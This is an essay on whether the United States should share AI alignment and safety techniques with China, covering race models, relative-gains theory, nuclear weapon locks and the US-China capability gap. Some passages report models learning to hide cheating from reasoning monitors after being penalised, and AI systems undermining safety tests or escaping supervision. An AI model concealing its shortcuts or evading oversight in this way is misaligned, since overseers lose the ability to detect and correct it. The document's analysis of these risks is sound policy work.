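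A 2% gain in capability is also hard to interpret. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a task requiring 50 correct steps in a row in about 8% of attempts. If each step becomes 2% more reliable, at 96.9%, the agent will finish about 21% of the time. A small gain on a benchmark of single steps would therefore make the agent more than twice as likely to complete long tasks, including harmful ones such as breaking into a network.

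RLHF shows how Sheehan's test could fail. In 2022, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 and did worse on several capability tests, so an official relying on those measures would easily have passed RLHF. Yet people strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and OpenAI soon used RLHF in ChatGPT, one of the most successful consumer products ever released.

The rule is more useful if officials ask for more than two percentages. The first percentage should refer to a particular harm, and both should come from tests of the same model before and after the change. The tests should include long tasks and realistic uses, and officials should also compare the new technique with what the rival already does. If a direct technical exchange still looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

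## Does making a rival's AI safer make everyone safer?

Sheehan's rule of thumb doesn't specify who benefits when a system becomes safer. If a Chinese company uses an American technique to make its models safer, the people who use those models gain most. Americans gain only if some of the failures it prevents would have harmed them. The case for helping a rival is therefore strongest for harms that cross borders. Its supporters usually have in mind accidents, misuse by criminals and terrorists, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them.

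### Harms that cross borders

Many AI accidents mainly harm people in the country where they happen. If an AI system in a Shanghai hospital recommends the wrong dose, nearly all the victims will be in China, and preventing the next such error would not make Americans safer. An accident is more likely to cause harm abroad when the system controls something that reaches across borders, such as a computer network or a missile force. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describe an AI adviser that wrongly concludes that another state is about to attack and recommends striking first. If the government followed that advice, a software error would have started a war. Harm can also spread without a military attack. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic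 of 1977–78 probably began in a research laboratory.

Misuse crosses borders more easily, because a criminal can use a tool from any country. Criminal groups have stolen cyberweapons that the American government built and used them against people around the world. Stafford and colleagues note that stolen cyberweapon code is already a weapon, while someone who steals a missile design still needs materials and a factory. Criminals don't need to steal open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and report have been used in many cases of misuse.

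The two governments share a stronger interest in stopping some kinds of misuse than others, though. A government might tolerate hackers who rob only its rival's banks. It has much more reason to fear a terrorist with an engineered virus, which would spread to its own population whatever the terrorist intended.

Loss of control would be the hardest of the three to contain, and people disagree most about how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues regard the growing ability of AI systems to undermine safety tests as an early warning. They add that leading developers now use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works. If a very capable system escaped this supervision and spread to computers abroad, it could harm people there regardless of which country had built it.

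### When the least careful developer decides

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far AI safety fits this description. Its sixteen authors include Sheehan and researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits well, since every country would benefit from it and none could use it up. Developers will probably supply too little of it, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions, gets only part of the benefit, and can benefit from others' precautions for free.

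A safety method is different from the safety it produces. A laboratory can keep its method secret, so the method need not be a public good. But if a rival has an accident because it lacks that method, the laboratory's own country may suffer too.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways in which contributions to a public good can combine:

- Aggregate effort: everyone's contributions add up, as when countries jointly stopped using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
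- Weakest link: the outcome depends on whoever does least, as with the surveillance of infectious diseases.
- Single best shot: one success is enough for everyone, such as a discovery that others can copy.

Finding an alignment technique is mostly a best-shot problem, since only one laboratory has to succeed. Using it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the technique makes a developer's systems safer only if that developer adopts it. The leader therefore has a reason to share, because if it keeps a discovery secret, it has paid for the research and still faces the risk from everyone else's systems.

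The least careful developer matters more for some harms than for others. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen can try ten models and use the one that agrees. Improving the nine that refuse achieves nothing, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the model with the weakest safeguards. For the same reason, a better safeguard for a closed Chinese model will do little good if the terrorist can download an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards.

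With accidents, every developer adds some risk of its own. Say that American developers have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that hits both countries, that Chinese developers have a 5% chance, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6.0%

A technique that halves a developer's risk lowers the total risk to about 5.5% if only American developers use it, and to about 3.0% if developers in both countries do. If the United States kept the technique to itself, it would get about a sixth of the available reduction. These figures are invented, and the American developers could just as well be the less careful ones, in which case China would have the same reason to share its methods with the United States.

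The argument assumes that the careless developer would use what it received. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. So a new technique is most valuable to a rival that wants to be careful but doesn't know how, since a rival that already ignores published precautions will probably ignore the new one too.

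### The case for handing over alignment techniques

Suppose a follower in AI is going to build very capable systems anyway and would not find a particular alignment technique itself in time. The leader has good reason to share the technique if an uncontrolled system would harm the leader too, and if the technique lowers the chance of that harm by enough to outweigh any advantage the follower gains. The leader then benefits even if it gets nothing in return. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources, and enough at stake, to supply a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this role in AI safety.

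People who accept all this can still disagree about sharing, because they disagree about how bad it would be for the rival to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues express this difference simply in their model of a race between two states. A state receives 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if the rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number η, which they call enmity, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a state loses by coming second.

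Now give the leader a 60% chance of winning with a system that is 95% likely to work safely, and let the follower's system be only 80% likely to do so. An alignment technique would raise the follower's figure to 95%, but would also help it compete, which cuts the leader's chance of winning to 55%. The leader's expected payoff is:

- before sharing: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 × (1 − η)
- after sharing: 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.95 × (1 − η)

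With η at 0.2, sharing raises the leader's payoff from about 0.83 to 0.86. With η at 0.9, it lowers the payoff from 0.60 to 0.57. Sharing makes no difference to the payoff when η is about 0.56. Officials who see a Chinese lead as a "grave danger", as Amodei does, would choose a high η and might refuse to share a technique that they agree would prevent accidents. At η = 1, they would consider a safe Chinese victory no better than a disaster, so they would gain nothing from making the rival safer. But if the technique gave the follower no competitive help, sharing would raise the leader's payoff at any η below 1.

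Some lessons come close to that. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning can teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning. Google later reported the same problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a training run in which it mistakenly penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it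 does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A Chinese developer can use this lesson without seeing either company's code, weights or data. It only has to leave the model's written reasoning out of the penalty. Doing so preserves a useful warning sign and does little to make the model more capable. A developer that didn't know the lesson could see open cheating become rarer, conclude that its model had become more honest, and release a model that was better at hiding what it did. Both companies published their findings openly, so nobody had to decide whether to share them with China in particular.

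Most alignment research is harder to separate from capability. Blomquist and colleagues list technical alignment research among the areas closely tied to capability, and contrast it with shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response procedures. Alignment techniques can also make a model follow a censor's rules more reliably.

### Who accepts the premise

Prominent Chinese scientists have publicly endorsed the idea that AI safety is a shared interest. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in Venice. They declared it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good" because the risks were global, and called for emergency preparedness agreements and funds for independent research on safety and verification. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's account of the meeting, opens with the 1955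 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war.

Two months before the Venice meeting, Chinese academic and government institutions released a report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues, two of whom (Kai Jia and Jing Zhao) also worked on that report, point out that the scientists in Venice were mainly concerned with technical safeguards against catastrophe, while the Shanghai report treats knowledge about governing AI as the shared good and gives weight to fairness and balanced development. A Chinese delegation that accepts the phrase "global public good" may therefore ask for help with regulation and access to technology when the Americans have come to talk about alignment.

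Chinese leaders have made more general statements. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, which a driver needs to accelerate with confidence. Xi's call in Washington to keep AI under human control also implies that losing control would be bad for China. Neither leader said China wanted American alignment techniques or would offer its own.

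Bengio and colleagues, including Yao and Zhang, make the stronger claim that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party "at little to no competitive cost". But they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could include many of the techniques a follower would most want.

There are several reasons to doubt the premise. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that a state may worry less about AI accidents than about a competitor having capable AI. They also fear that calling safety everybody's responsibility could let the few companies that build the most powerful systems avoid theirs, and that companies might spend less on safety research if they had to give the results away. Developing countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their growth, much as some feared during climate negotiations that emissions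 limits would hold back their industries.

Some historical evidence supports the view that shared interest is too weak to make rivals cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, after the superpowers had become able to destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The same review summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. A government may be unwilling to help its main competitor prevent a disaster that only scientists predict.

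### Safer systems and bolder use

A different problem is that a rival may respond to a safety technique by taking more chances, just as RAND's driver with good brakes might drive faster. This can happen even if both governments agree that a disaster would hurt them both and the technique works exactly as its inventors promised. Economists call this risk compensation. Ding Xuexiang's version of the comparison also implied it, since the point of having brakes was to be able to accelerate.

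Take a rival that puts a risky system to use ten times a year, with a 2% chance of disaster each time:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

An American technique halves the chance to 1%. If the rival still makes ten deployments, the total risk falls to about 10%. If the safer system tempts it to make 25, the total becomes:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

Each deployment is now half as dangerous, but the total risk over the year is higher than before. It would be unchanged at about 20 deployments.

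Larger improvements are much harder to cancel out. If the technique cut the risk to 0.2% per deployment, the rival would need about 100 deployments to bring the total risk back to 18%, and 25 deployments would carry a total risk of about 5%. The effect also depends on what was limiting the rival's deployments. A company that was waiting for a safer product will deploy much more, but one that lacked chips or customers will not.

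There is some reason to expect companies to use AI agents much more if the agents become safer. Bengio and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of agents, so they regard progress in these areas as a way to enable innovation as well as a safeguard. They don't estimate how much more businesses would use agents if the risk halved, and that figure would determine whether safer agents make everyone safer.

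### A race in which safety can backfire

Stafford and colleagues built a formal model to find out when states would take more chances. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, can see the other's level, and has some chance of moving up a level after every round. In each round a state can do one of three things:

- wait and hope to learn more
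- use the most powerful version it can build
- use a weaker version that it understands better, if its knowledge allows

The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology without risk. The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both states receive −1, so each would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

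The researchers looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own. Where there were several, they chose the one with the least risk. In one example, the leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1, and enmity is fairly low at 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that a single use of the most powerful version causes a disaster:

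| Risk per use | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both use their most powerful version at every stage |
| About 17% to 20% | The follower waits; both use the most powerful version if it catches up |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the follower catches up, both use only the weaker version |

Safety research that lowered the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore remove the states' reason for caution. If we work through the example with the researchers' other assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Once both states are using the most powerful version, further research lowers that chance. But even at a risk of 6% per use, the overall chance of disaster is about 6%, still higher than the 4% when the risk per use was 21% and both states were cautious.

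Enmity makes a safety advance more likely to reduce the overall risk. Bitter rivals are willing to use the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so the advance has less caution to remove. But a leader with high enmity also places little value on a rival's safe victory, as the earlier calculation showed. Leaders may therefore be least willing to share a technique with the states where risk compensation is least likely to offset its benefits.

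According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable, or not very hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A hostile follower that is close behind may cut corners because it has little other chance of winning. Helping it draw level would make it more careful, which could reduce the danger to everyone. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general reason to close the gap between great powers, and suggest reducing enmity may be a better remedy.

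They do suggest that scientists deciding whether to share safety research with rival states may sometimes do better to wait until it reduces the danger substantially than to share every small advance. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use while serious risks remained.

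This advice applies more strongly to weapons than to chatbots, because the model has one prize and at most one winner, while AI companies sell many products at the same time. The model also assumes that states know exactly how dangerous each version is. A real developer may underestimate the danger and deploy anyway, in which case better safety would not make it less cautious. Finally, a safety advance in the model reaches both states at once, as a published paper would, so the results don't directly cover a technique that one state passes to the other.

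### What the states know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues approach the race from another angle. Each state in their model starts with a certain capability and chooses how much of its performance to give up for safety:

performance = capability − safety

Better performance raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, the state that is slightly ahead is almost certain to win, while in an indecisive one luck matters a lot. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state can change the result by sacrificing a little safety.

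Learning how capable a rival is can make a state more careful or less careful. States that find out they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that find out they are close may cut corners to get ahead. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress on long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Guest and Williams worry that talks about safety could reveal how capable a country's AI is. Such a disclosure might alarm a close rival, but it could also reassure a country that wrongly thinks it is behind.

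At first only the winner's safety counts in this model. The researchers then let the loser's safety count as well, which is more like AI, where a developer in second place can also cause a disaster. Both states become less careful. In the simplest version, in which neither state knows even its own capability, each multiplies its safety effort by:

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

Here γ is the winner's share of the influence on overall safety. If only the winner's safety matters, γ is 1 and nothing changes. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, γ is 0.5, and with enmity at 0.9 the factor is 0.55. Each state then makes 45% less effort, unless it was already at the maximum. Each state takes less care because it gets less of the benefit, which is the free-riding problem that Blomquist and colleagues describe.

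A good alignment technique would let a state reach the same level of safety while giving up less performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model this, because they assume that gaining a unit of safety always means giving up a unit of performance. A follower could use such a technique to become safer, or to go faster while staying as safe as before. Before sharing it, the leader would want to know which of these the follower would do.

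The leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In alignment, the leader might offer a technique on condition that the follower does not give its models control of certain weapons, and withhold the next technique if the follower broke its word. The leader gives up this leverage if it publishes openly, because it can't set conditions on research that anyone can read.

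### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

The best-known case of a state making its rival's most dangerous technology safer is the United States sharing permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Operators of a locked weapon receive the secret code to release it only in a crisis. Both countries faced a real danger of unauthorized use. President Dwight Eisenhower had allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even though, as Stafford and colleagues recount, he knew that a subordinate's foolish act could start a nuclear war.

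Because the Americans shared only the basic design of the lock, Soviet engineers didn't have to show anyone their warheads or trust an American-made device. Like other safety measures, a lock could encourage bolder behaviour, for instance by making a government more comfortable keeping weapons close to the front. The United States still judged that it would be safer if Soviet officers couldn't fire nuclear weapons on their own.

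The United States decided differently about Pakistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of Pakistani nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (The New York Times, 2007) that the United States had spent almost $100 million to help protect them. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. But after a debate, the Bush administration decided not to share permissive action links, citing legal restrictions. Pakistani officials were also wary of American technology, which they suspected might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads.

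Washington refused to share its warhead locks with Pakistan even though it had a strong interest in the security of Pakistan's weapons. Jeffrey Ding's finding that complex safety technologies require close cooperation and trust may explain why. By 2001 American engineers were building locks deep inside the warhead, so it was difficult to explain a modern lock without discussing the design of the weapon around it.

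The lesson about written reasoning is like the early locks, because a Chinese developer can apply it alone, without trusting any American software. An alignment technique that works only with a particular way of training a model is more like the later locks. To adapt it, engineers from the two companies might have to compare how they train their most advanced systems, and the Chinese company would have reason to check any code it received for a hidden switch.

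## When does a gain for both still shift the balance of power?

Even a safety method that works, contains no hidden switch and benefits both countries can leave one of them weaker relative to the other. Suppose sharing an American technique for keeping AI agents on task is worth 5 units to the United States, because it makes a Chinese accident less likely, and 8 to China, whose companies also get a better product. An American official might still refuse to share it because China would gain 3 units more than the United States. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains, and have long debated when it stops states from cooperating.

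### Grieco's objection

Grieco (1988) gave the objection its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Grieco defended realism, a school of thought that starts from the fact that no world government can enforce promises between states or protect them from attack. Grieco's opponents accepted that fact but thought international institutions could still help self-interested states cooperate.

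According to Grieco, states care less about gaining as much as possible than about not losing ground to others. As Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, recounts, Grieco expected a state to turn down an arrangement, or leave it, if its partner would gain more, even when the state's own gain was large. Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of the arrangement to the state, V is its own gain and W is its partner's. The number k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. In the example, the value to the United States is:

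U = 5 − k(8 − 5) = 5 − 3k

Sharing therefore benefits the United States only if k is below 5/3, or about 1.67. At k = 1, sharing is worth 2 to the United States, and at k = 2 it is worth −1. More generally, the break-even value of k is the state's own gain divided by the gap.

Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's words. Under Grieco's wording, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept. Anyone who uses the formula to argue against sharing a safety method must therefore show that China would gain more and also that the gap is wide compared with the American gain, or that the United States has reason to mind it a great deal.

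Lieshout also criticised Grieco for ignoring what happens if the states don't cooperate. A state may join an alliance even though it hates that its ally gains more, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. In AI, the common threat could be an engineered epidemic or a system that nobody can control. Suppose the American technique also prevents a disaster with an expected harm of 10 to each country. The gains become 15 and 18. The gap is still 3, but the break-even value of k rises from 1.67 to 5.

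It also matters which benefits count towards the gap. In Grieco's account, states fear a partner's growing capabilities, but many of a safety method's benefits have little to do with power. If a Chinese hospital's AI system makes fewer dosage errors, patients benefit but the Chinese army doesn't get stronger. An official who counts the whole Chinese benefit as a loss to the United States will reject some exchanges that pose no threat.

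### More states, or more costly wars

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If the United States shares its technique only with China, it falls 3 units behind China but moves 5 units ahead of every country that gets nothing. A state with many rivals can also fall behind by staying out while the others cooperate.

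This reply offers little reassurance about AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The reply is more convincing for a country such as Britain or Singapore, which has several possible partners and doesn't compete with China for first place.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this with economics, where a company wants as much profit as possible whether it has many competitors or none, but behaves differently in the two cases. For states, a crucial constraint is whether a rival could benefit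 from turning its gain into force.

Imagine two states that split a prize worth 100 equally and have an even chance of winning it all in a war. Cooperation then raises one state's chance of winning to 55%. The value of going to war, for that state, depends on what fighting costs it:

- if fighting costs 20: 0.55 × 100 − 20 = 35
- if fighting costs 3: 0.55 × 100 − 3 = 52

The state already has 50 in peacetime, so it would attack only if it expected to lose little by fighting. Its gain from cooperation is the same whether those losses are small or large. Before cooperating, it would not have attacked even with the smaller losses, because war would have been worth only 47. In this version of the argument, k rises when attack is easy and falls when defence is strong, so it doesn't depend on attitude alone.

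Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely damaging to both, so a slightly better Chinese AI model is unlikely to make war attractive. But a state can use a gain in hacking ability without starting a war, and with much less damage to itself. Powell's reply therefore supports sharing a method for removing dangerous biological knowledge from AI models far more than it supports sharing one that makes a hacking agent reliable.

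Grieco, Powell and Snidal never fully settled the matter. In their later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments. Snidal offered another proof that the effect of relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to worry about gaps in gains. In AI, economic pressure is an obvious reason. The United States already limits Chinese access to advanced chips without threatening to use force.

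### How large is the American lead?

How much a shared method could shift power depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. Some researchers measure the lead by how many months ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

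Other estimates from that spring were similar. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of roughly seven months and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's estimate of about six. Amodei thought Chinese developers might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by three to twelve months, which covers most of these figures. Because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, that range is a reasonable guide to the gap between the countries.

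In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

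Results on tests of particular skills were more mixed. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). But it answered only about 39% of the hardest questions on a test of expert mathematics, far behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models.

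Hacking matters more to the balance of power than website design, and the gap between open and closed models has narrowed there too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

Percentages can make the American lead in AI look smaller than it is. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a gap of a few points can take a lot of work to close on a difficult test and almost none on an easy one. On LMArena, for example,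 where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the American lead was 27.7 rating points overall and 46.3 on expert tasks, according to Geopolitechs.

The trend may also be reversing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying models through their outputs. Together, these figures suggest an overall American lead of roughly four to nine months in late 2026. The two countries are nearly level in some commercial coding, but the United States has a clearer lead in the hardest mathematics.

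### Would research flow only one way?

All of those figures describe what models can do, and nobody seems to have measured the lead in safety research. RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States "quite clearly leads" in technical safety, but gave no figures. If RAND is right, the United States would give China more than it received in an exchange of technical methods.

China might also benefit more than the United States from each method. RAND points out that the more efficient designs inspired by interpretability research are especially useful to developers with few resources, such as Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. A design that halves the computing needed for training helps an American laboratory too, but developers with the fewest chips gain the most.

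Still, the United States can learn from China. When RAND wrote, all three of China's AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting. American policymakers had discussed reporting schemes but hadn't settled how to run one, so China had practical experience to offer. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University also contributed to the research priorities published by Bengio and colleagues.

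Even if all the shared research came from the United States, China wouldn't get all the benefits, because Americans also gain when a method prevents an accident that would have affected them. Counting the results each side shares is therefore a poor way to judge an exchange.

Talks can also provide information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can learn about the United States in the same meetings, so the United States gains an advantage only if it learns more than it reveals.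 Chinese officials who read Chu's remarks would also have good reason to limit what they reveal by sending diplomats instead of engineers.

### Would China find the result anyway?

Withholding a method from China helps the United States only until Chinese researchers find it themselves, as RAND expects them to do in most cases. The gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates how long that might take. If Chinese developers match an American model about eight months after its release, they have probably rediscovered many of the methods behind it by then, or found others that work as well.

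Methods that improve products are likely to be rediscovered soonest, because every company has a commercial reason to look for them. Secrecy may therefore protect dual-use methods only briefly, which weakens the case for withholding them. A company has less reason to look for a pure safety method, since it may not know, for example, that its model is hiding its cheating. A rival might go without such a method for years unless someone shares it, so the case for sharing is stronger.

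A delay of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI starts to do most AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

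A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and its research becomes five times faster once AI can do it. China's research speeds up by the same amount when it reaches that point, eight months later. By then, American developers will have made as much progress as they would have made in 40 months at the old speed:

8 months × 5 = 40 months of progress

If an American safety method had saved Chinese developers two months on the way to the critical point, the American lead there would be six months, and it would grow to only 30 months of progress. The method would then have reduced the eventual American lead by ten months of progress instead of two. The reduction would be larger if research kept accelerating as the models improved, and smaller if a shortage of chips or electricity slowed the automated research.

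How much the relative gain matters therefore depends on what people expect from advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with two others. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without letting any country overpower the rest, so a lead of months would matter mainly commercially. People who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI. For them, being first has no value unless somebody learns to control the system, and a method that helped with this would be worth sharing even if the United States lost its whole lead as a result.

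There is little evidence yet that a short lead becomes permanent. Anthropic once told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of development. Chinese developers stayed within about a year of the leaders through 2026, although the prediction mostly concerns what happens afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) accepts that a small early lead might grow, but doubts that it would let one country dominate the others. To dominate, a country would have to reduce the damage it would suffer from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. In the example about war, AI would have to reduce the losses from fighting from enormous to small.

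### The price of keeping the lead

Patell and Guest also describe a danger that Grieco's formula leaves out. If Chinese leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, they might attack first or let their own developers take reckless risks to catch up. They might also not distinguish between the American government and American companies. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Withholding safety research could therefore make the United States less safe even if it preserved the American lead.

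Secrecy also hinders research at home. An American laboratory can't publish a method for Americans only, so keeping it from China also keeps it from most American researchers, who might have found its flaws or improved it. The harm is greatest for methods that many developers need, and much smaller for a hacking tool that only a few specialists should have anyway.

### Beijing's side of the calculation

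Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about who gains more. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. They could read the new American interest in safety talks as a sign that the lead has shrunk, and suspect that the talks are meant to slow China down.

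The suspicion has some basis. If Washington requires American companies to submit powerful models for review before release, Chinese companies can catch up while the American companies wait. Geopolitechs expects this to give the United States a strong reason to press China to adopt similar checks. Chinese checks could make both countries safer, but they would also protect the American lead.

Joint testing could also enable surveillance, because thorough checks of an AI system may require access to its training data, weights and code. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would let American intelligence agencies study China's leading AI companies and perhaps obtain sensitive industrial or government data. Beijing would probably refuse any inspection of its models' internals, but tests without that access might not convince the Americans.

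One-way sharing could also make China dependent on the United States. A Chinese developer that built its safeguards around an American tool might need American updates to keep them working, and the United States could cut off those updates as it has cut off chips. A published method that Chinese engineers can rebuild for themselves carries much less of this risk. Chinese analysts quoted by Geopolitechs also fear that China might accept real limits, and that Congress or a later president might then abandon the deal and cite the same arrangements as evidence of Chinese bad faith.

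Because of these worries, each government may believe the other would gain more from the same exchange. If k is above zero for both, they could both reject it, even if it would leave both better off and their real gains would be equal.

### Which research is most exposed

The objection is strongest against methods that only American laboratories have, that Chinese developers would take a long time to find, and that a state could use to gain military or economic power. For example, techniques for making AI agents dependable over long tasks prevent accidents, but they also make agents better at running businesses and breaking into networks. The objection applies even more strongly to techniques for supervising AI systems that do research, because these techniques could help a laboratory automate its research sooner and reach the point where a short lead may grow quickly.

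Elicitation methods and difficult hacking tests can also favor one side if they show a developer how to get more out of a model it already has. Interpretability results carry this risk mainly when they reduce the computing power a model needs.

The objection is weak for the warning about penalising a model's written reasoning, because sharing that warning would give China safer models but little power. Methods for removing a model's knowledge of pathogens are also hard to turn into military power, though they may help Chinese companies sell open models. Incident reports are even less of a problem when they describe what went wrong without revealing how the system works, and the United States may have as much to learn from exchanging them as China does.

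## Why is verification research the leading candidate for joint work?

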